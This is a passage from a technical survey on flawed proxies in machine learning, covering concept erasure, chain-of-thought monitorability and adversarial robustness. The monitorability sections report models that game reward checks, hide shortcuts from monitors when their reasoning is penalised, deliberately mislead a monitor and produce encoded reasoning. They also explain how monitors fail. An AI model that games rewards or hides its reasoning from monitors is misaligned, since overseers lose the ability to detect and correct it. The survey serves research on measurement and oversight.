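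He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar gap for LEACE. They erased facial attributes from the activations of four image models and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but this follows from the theorem, so it isn't evidence about other data or other probes. On new images, where the class means are only approximately equal, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

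Several methods try to remove non-linear traces as well. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that non-linear probes still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing on three text datasets after even the best earlier methods were applied. The paper's method minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of the activations and of the concept. In the XOR example this criterion is above zero, because the product ab varies with the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only when the activations and the concept are independent. The method brought the paper's probes close to chance, but it relies on an estimate from a finite sample and could miss a sufficiently irregular dependence.

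*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that erasure is perfect if the edited activations are independent of the concept and the original activations can be reconstructed from the edited ones plus the concept. The first condition is the target itself, so the theorem can't be used to check whether a trained eraser has met it. For that, the researchers rely on statistical tests and probes. In their test on short biographies, probes identified gender about 56% of the time, which is roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting profession was about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was about 61% with the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method.

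Belrose and colleagues conjecture that any practical method that stops all non-linear probes from detecting a concept will also destroy other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. They reason that the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would then have to find something that no efficient probe can detect.

### Leaks within groups

Even zero mutual information between the activations and a concept may not be enough if whoever reads the activations knows something else. He and colleagues give another XOR example, in which the concept Z and a task label W are independent fair bits and the activations store only W XOR Z. The activations share no information with Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z. A better target in this case is the information that the activations add about Z once W is known.

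He et al. show that this matters for real data. In their example, a hospital shares activations from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely related, and predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The overall attack on the activations reached only 0.804, which is below the score from the diagnosis alone and so seems to suggest, wrongly, that the activations reveal nothing more.

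Stronger linear erasure provably cannot solve this problem. When the task and the concept are associated, the class means for the concept cannot be equal both in the whole population and within each diagnosis, unless the activations lose all linear information about the diagnosis. LEACE equalised the overall means and lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis kept the AUROC at 0.865, and its leakage within each diagnosis (0.767) was about the same as LEACE's. An audit of the whole population would wrongly rate the variant as worse, because it leaves more overall information about the tube in the activations.

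### Whether the model uses the concept

A probe may be able to read a concept from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that concept. The probe may even have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the probe can learn only by memorising it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging with activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence of how the model represents grammar.

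One weakness of control tasks is that the activations also identify the input word, which helps the probe memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on a similar control task, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks also don't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

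In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) use INLP to remove a property from BERT's activations and measure how much worse the model becomes at its own task, in this case predicting words that were visible in its input. Since any large deletion does some damage, they compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction: intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
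|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's representations, one at a time, and found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and that property's importance to the model. A probe could easily find where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. One of the six results is hard to interpret, because the removal method, INLP, deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion was almost as harmful.

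Removing too much can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a concept. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE, which deleted far fewer dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's peak at layer 6 was therefore probably a side effect of deleting other information.

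Removing too little causes the opposite error. Many researchers delete only the direction their probe found and, if the model's performance holds up, conclude that the model doesn't need the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this conclusion can be wrong, using an example in which activations store the same bit y twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first copy disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second, and so can the model. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, new probes almost always matched the original probe's accuracy after such a deletion. In one pretrained model that had to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Deleting all the directions that INLP found destroyed almost all of the model's ability to do the task.

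Jiang recommends training a new probe after every deletion, which takes little compute and would have exposed this error. But a linear probe can't detect a concept stored as in the XOR example. In that case, INLP would delete nothing, and the model would perform exactly as before even if it relied entirely on the concept.

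## Judging whether written reasoning reveals what a model is doing

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have a second model, called a monitor, read this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to pass a test without solving the problem. Researchers target two quantities, faithfulness and monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produces the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour from the text.

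Written reasoning can inform the reader even if it did not shape the model's answer, as when a model settles on an answer before writing anything and then admits that it is a guess. It is also possible for every written step to contribute to the answer while the text omits the step that matters most. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

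### Hints, edits and judges' scores

A model's internal process is hard to read, so researchers infer from its behaviour whether its written reasoning is faithful. Some truncate the reasoning, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer suggests that the model did not depend on the text, although the model could also have corrected an inserted mistake without writing the correction down.

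Other researchers count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that the model used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. This shows that written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer. But a model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, so these rates may not carry over to tasks that a model can only solve by writing out the steps.

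Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use two proxies for monitorability in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They have a judge model score reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output). They intend the scores as an early warning and a lower bound on monitorability, since an automated monitor may understand text that a human cannot. The scores do not test for text written to manipulate the judge or for answers that depart from the preceding reasoning.

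*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures detection directly, by multiplying the share of misconduct that a monitor catches by the share of good conduct that it clears. If a model misbehaves in 5% of cases, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate but scores zero on this measure. Evaluators can use the measure only in cases where they know what the model did. In some tests, they change the prompt and see how the behaviour responds, but behaviour also varies by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that makes the estimates more robust to cases where this chance variation dominates.

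### An information measure of monitorability

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose a proxy that requires no such labels. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of interest, such as whether the output cheats. Their target is I(Y;Z|X), the information the reasoning gives about the property beyond what the prompt gives. They prove that an ideal monitor gains at most √(2 I(Y;Z|X)) in accuracy from seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt. With 0.005 nats of information, for example, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

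Calculating the target takes labels for every property that a developer might worry about. The proxy is I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning gives about the whole output. Since Y depends only on the output and the prompt, the two are related by

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The last term is never negative, so the proxy is an upper bound on the target. Suppose a program either cheats or doesn't, and uses either a loop or recursion, with all four combinations equally likely. If the reasoning reveals only the choice between loop and recursion, the proxy is one bit and the target is zero. If a model can't solve a task without written reasoning, this analysis implies only that the proxy is above zero, though some researchers argue that reasoning is trustworthy on such tasks.

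To estimate the proxy, Anwar and colleagues have the model answer each prompt 16 times. For an output o with its own reasoning z, the estimate is

ln π(o|z,x) − ln[ (1/16) Σₖ π(o|zₖ,x) ],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output and the sum runs over all 16 reasoning texts. If the output is equally likely under four of the texts, including its own, and impossible under the rest, the estimate is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. This is a form of InfoNCE with the model itself as the critic, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 16, about 2.8 nats.

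The estimate is on average a lower bound on I(O;Z|X), which is an upper bound on the target. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the target.

The target also differs from what most people mean by monitorability. If a model always cheats on a certain prompt and always admits it, I(Y;Z|X) is zero, because anyone who knows the model's behavior could predict the cheating from the prompt alone. A real monitor doesn't know that behavior in advance and would learn a lot from the admission.

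### Two sources of monitor error

A real monitor does worse than the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the error into two parts. The information gap is the KL divergence between the model's actual distribution of outputs, given its reasoning, and the distribution the monitor predicts. It is large when the monitor can't interpret the reasoning. The elicitation error is the KL divergence between the correct verdict on an output and the monitor's verdict, and it is large when the monitor would misjudge an output even if shown it. The loss of accuracy is at most √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)), so a total of 0.02 nats could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

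The two errors have different remedies. Developers can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on samples of the model's reasoning and outputs, or remove it by using the model as its own monitor. This would explain an earlier finding that a model trained to reason in code is best monitored by itself. Developers can reduce the elicitation error by using a stronger monitor or asking it a clearer question. The researchers expect this error to be the larger problem while models remain poor at encoded reasoning.

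The framework leaves out one of the main reasons for reading a chain of thought. The property Y depends on the output, so by the data processing inequality an ideal reader of the output would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that monitors may still do better with the reasoning because the property is easier to recognise there. V-information can capture this advantage, unlike mutual information. The framework may also not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether it knows it is being tested.

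### Rewarding the proxy

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether rewarding the proxy keeps a model monitorable. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, on models with 7 billion parameters. The scoring for each of the three tasks had a loophole. Programs had to pass only two visible tests, a maths checker accepted any negative number, and translations of mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean only had to compile. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

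On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward ignored the monitor. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar result without a monitor. Models trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model learned to cheat while their reasoning described a real attempt at the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests one possible cause. Rewards for good-looking outputs may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

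When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for satisfying the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks. When they also rewarded the information estimate, the programming model stopped cheating, the maths model never started, and the Lean model cheated less but did not stop. They used rank correlation to measure how closely the estimate and the monitor's accuracy moved together during training. Rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise and fall together.

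| Task | Monitor reward only | Monitor and information rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Maths | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Lean | −0.10 | −0.42 |

Both columns also include the ordinary task reward. With that reward alone, the correlation on Lean was 0.33.

The two high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that fall steadily during training have a high rank correlation, whether or not one depends on the other. The estimate could also fall only because the model's 16 outputs become more alike as it settles on one way of cheating.

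The lower correlations in the right-hand column could be a sign of Goodhart's law, but they could also be harmless, because if both quantities stay high, the only variation left to correlate is noise. Anwar and colleagues favour the harmless reading, and the monitor's accuracy did stay high on the programming and maths tasks. But accuracy depends on how common cheating is. Once a model has stopped cheating, a monitor that flags nothing is almost always right. Guan and colleagues' measure would distinguish such a monitor from a useful one if enough cheating remained to test it on. The drop in cheating is good evidence that the reward helped, but less direct evidence that the reasoning became easier to monitor.

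The judges' scores were a poor guide to how well the monitors worked in these experiments. Legibility was at least 3.9 out of 4 in every final model, including those whose monitors did badly. On the maths task, coverage rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when the researchers added the monitor reward, but the monitor became less accurate. The reasoning was readable and looked complete, but it did not match what the model went on to do. Emmons and colleagues had said their scores do not cover this kind of failure.

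### Testing whether models game the proxy

A model could raise the information estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such copying in their main experiments, but those models may have lacked the information that copying would be rewarded. As a stress test, they trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions with three prompts. One was standard, one explained that the grader rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and one described the estimator and how to exploit it.

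| Reward | Prompt | Information estimate | Answer copied at least twice | Judged deliberate gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Standard | 0.0509 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Information | Explains what the grader rewards | 0.0642 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Information | Explains how to exploit the estimator | 0.0578 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task only | Standard | 0.0389 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Task only | Explains how to exploit the estimator | 0.0414 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

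Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the estimate. They say this is to be expected because the estimate compares each output with all 16 reasoning texts, so repeating an answer gains nothing if the other texts predict the same answer.

Their figures only partly support this conclusion. With the standard prompt, the estimate was 0.0120 higher with the information reward than without it (0.0509 against 0.0389). Telling the model what the grader rewards was associated with a larger further increase of 0.0133. The coverage score fell from 3.81 to 3.52, so the higher estimate did not come with more complete reasoning. Some of the increase may have another cause, since the model trained with the standard prompt also answered fewer questions correctly (82% against 91%), and no task-only run used the same explanation. The argument about repeated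 answers also applies only when the attempts agree, because copying each answer into its own reasoning raises the estimate when the answers differ.

The low rates in the last column depend on how the researchers counted gaming. A judge model labelled a case as gaming only if it found evidence in the model's writing that the model was deliberately exploiting the grader, so it could miss gaming that the model didn't mention. The experiment therefore shows that openly deliberate gaming was rare, while the behaviour that the reward might encourage became about 14 times as common.

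Another experiment exposed a more serious gap. Anwar and colleagues rewarded small models for solving equations while leading the monitor to expect a wrong answer. They added the information reward to see if it would keep the reasoning readable. In one of five runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor. In three, it partly misled the monitor, and in the fifth, it produced heavily encoded reasoning and failed at the equations. The encoded run had by far the highest information estimate. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so text that only the model can interpret still counts as informative. Anwar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using another model's probabilities, perhaps the monitor's, which would bring the proxy closer to V-information.

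In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used the information reward in a separate stage after ordinary training, without a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models they had not degraded this way, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, a result that does not depend on the model having stopped misbehaving.

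### A penalty that reached the reasoning

When developers optimise a model's written reasoning, it can become a less reliable sign of what the model is doing. In a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, the vocabulary associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who used the vocabulary as a proxy would have wrongly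 concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The vocabulary count would then have exaggerated even the decline in open discussion. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

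### Monitorability in late 2026

Developers also try to forecast monitorability from what models can do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, uses two proxies. One is how well a model solves problems without writing reasoning, since a model that doesn't need the text can leave things out of it. The other is controllability, or how well a model can change its reasoning text on request, since a model with this skill might also be able to hide things from a monitor.

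The study found that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with a greater ability to reason without writing.

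Both proxies measure what a model can do, but a model that can hide its reasoning may still write it out. A low score is not fully reassuring either. In March 2026, OpenAI called the low controllability of frontier models "good news" for monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) later found limitations in the benchmarks and warned against unwarranted confidence in low scores. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its reasoning than any current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet.

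More direct tests also show a decline in monitorability. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute concludes from its pre-deployment tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish a separate indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators get worse together, the one earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

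## Measuring robustness to small changes in the input

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. The target quantity is how often a model stays correct under the worst change that preserves the input's meaning. Nobody can compute this, because there is no formula for meaning and there are too many possible changes to try.

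Researchers make three substitutions to measure robustness. They treat a change as preserving the input's meaning if the changed input stays within a small numerical distance of the original. They use the most damaging change an attack finds within that distance as a stand-in for the worst one possible. Because the error rate changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, they use a smooth loss instead for both attacks and training.

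### Numerical distance and meaning

The usual distances, called Lp distances, treat an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255.

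Lp distance can be large even when the meaning stays the same. Moving a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L∞ distance is 1, the maximum possible and about 32 times the CIFAR-10 limit. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation has a similar effect on ordinary photographs. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) that rotations and translations fool state-of-the-art models, so a good score within a small Lp distance does not show robustness to these everyday changes.

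Lp distance can also be small when the meaning changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They then tested a model proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any pixel changes within an L∞ distance of 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The model agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50 digits, because it kept giving the original answer. The proof was correct, but the model was robust to changes that should have altered its answer.

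Suppose every pixel in an image of a digit is pure black (0) or pure white (1), and an attacker may change each one by up to 0.4. A model that first rounds each pixel to the nearer extreme will recover the original image, so no permitted change can affect its prediction. But a person would see any grey strokes the attacker added to the black background and might read a different digit.

Training for more robustness made this problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues compared an undefended network with five robust models on the edited digits that people had relabelled. At a limit of 0.4, the undefended network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time, and the robust models agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Agreement fell as they trained networks to be more robust against L∞ changes. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy keeps improving while the target gets worse.

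Researchers could try to replace Lp distances with one that follows human perception. A perfect perceptual distance would place every image closer to all images with the same meaning than to any image with a different meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had one could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

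Imperfect distances may still be better than Lp, but the evidence is mixed. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes a behavioural study in which no pixel norm fitted human perception, and neither did several alternatives, including distances between a neural network's internal representations of two images. It also surveys 27 widely cited papers that used pixel norms. Half used them because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that they match perception, and the rest gave no justification. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), in contrast, concludes that a learned distance called LPIPS closely approximates the set of changes that people cannot see. However, a learned distance comes from a network, so it may also miss some changes.

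Changes of meaning also affect the CIFAR-10 benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under a strong attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 altered images that the model had got wrong. The researchers judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original object, and excluding them raises the model's accuracy to 79.49%. If people can label every image that the model got right, average human accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%. The human panel was small and came from the research team, but the team's formula for how accuracy grows with model size and data also levels off near 90%. A model that scored much higher would have to give the original label to images in which people see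 something else.

A more direct test compares robust models with people on images where the models disagree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust models classify differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models used to make the pictures matched individual people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because exactly one model in each pair agrees with any given answer, so the result mainly shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. Results for 17 other robust models are more informative, because the researchers did not use them to make or choose the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other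 81.3% of the time.

### What a failed attack shows

Even with a fixed distance, nobody can check every image within it, so most attacks search by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the model's loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, takes a step in that direction, moves the image back within the permitted distance if the step took it outside, and repeats.

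If PGD makes a model misclassify 40 out of 100 images, the model's true accuracy on the 100 images under the worst permitted changes is at most 60%. It could be much lower, because the attack may have missed damaging changes to the other 60. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, and it can make a defence look stronger than it is.

An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Suppose an attacker can reach either of two altered images. For image A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. For image B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. Image A has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.71), but the model classifies image A correctly and image B incorrectly.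 An attack that found the highest loss would therefore return image A and be recorded as a failure.

### How gradient masking misled researchers

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead attacks to damaging changes that still exist. Large scores alone can cause this. Suppose a model gives the correct class a score of 1 and the only other class a score of 0, so the correct class has a probability of 0.73. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 changes none of the model's decisions, but the probability now differs from 1 by about e^−1000, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero. When they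 divided its scores by a constant, the same attack estimated its robustness much more accurately.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some of these passed the image through a cleaning step that has no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some used such a long chain of computation that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful.

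The researchers found ways around each of these obstacles. A cleaning step returns an image close to the one it receives, so they ran the step as usual but computed the gradient as if it did nothing. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Five of the seven kept an accuracy of 5% or less when not combined with adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Adversarial training was itself the best-known defence that did not mask its gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not contradict its inventors' claims.

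Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. Something is wrong with an attack if a single large step does better than many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with it. The simplest check is to remove the distance limit. An attacker who may replace the whole image should always succeed, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on ballot classifiers, reports that one model kept 16% accuracy against one such attack, so masking still occurs in recent work.

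The 2018 results changed how researchers tested defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence, in 2017. A third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. The team attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The groups behind the defences all confirmed that the attacks worked, except for one that did not reply.

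These attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original evaluations. Many of the original tests reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. In others, the attack maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search could have failed, as in the example of images A and B. Researchers have also re-evaluated published defences for language models with adaptive attacks and found many much weaker than first reported.

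### AutoAttack and image robustness in 2026

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that would not depend on the skill of the person running it. It combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that compares the correct class's score with those of other classes and divides by a difference between scores, so multiplying all scores by 1,000 does not change the loss. A third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps it against models that mask them.

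On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, which made results from different groups comparable.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. The two positions are compatible, since failing AutoAttack proves that a defence is weaker than claimed, while passing it shows only that one more attack failed. Designers can also optimise against a fixed test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure that handles every kind of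 defence.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares the leaders on RobustBench with ordinary models. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Dataset | L∞ limit | Most robust model, under AutoAttack | Most robust model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
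| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from the choice of network. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so published progress on these tests has slowed.

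All three leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of an adversarially trained network's internal features around their average values. A blocked feature has no gradient, so an evaluator would want to include attacks that don't need gradients, such as Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack.

Robustness to one kind of change often does not extend to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Under the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

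### What a robustness certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a certain distance can alter a model's decision. It gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Most early certification methods could not handle very large networks, but randomised smoothing could. Other researchers had introduced it with weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A tight guarantee gives the largest distance certifiable from the same information.

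Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. To classify an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this top class under noise. If p is above ½, the answer of g cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

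To prove this, suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ, which also shifts the centre of the noise. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability p around the original image, the one that loses the most probability after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, by an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Its probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the shift. This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The real f does at least as well as this worst case, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network.

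Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it from samples, which limits the radius they can certify. Suppose f gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies. We can then conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, but not that it is 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ to this bound gives 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.9. A classifier that gave the same answer for every possible image would be robust at any distance, but its certified radius would also be only 1.9. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 2.2, and a radius of 3 would take about 7 billion.

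More noise raises the limit on the certified radius but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. The best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change a single pixel value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to f on its own. It guarantees that g's answer is constant within the certified radius, but not that the answer is correct. Sampling error also gives each certificate up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In use, g estimates its answer by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and it abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker may be able to force it to abstain without leaving the certified radius.

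The certificate also has the faults of L2 distance as a proxy for meaning. If the striped picture is a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving it by one pixel is an L2 change of 224, far beyond any radius in these experiments. Conversely, an attacker may be able to hide or replace a small object within the certified radius, in which case the model is guaranteed to keep an answer that is now wrong.

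### Training on a smooth loss

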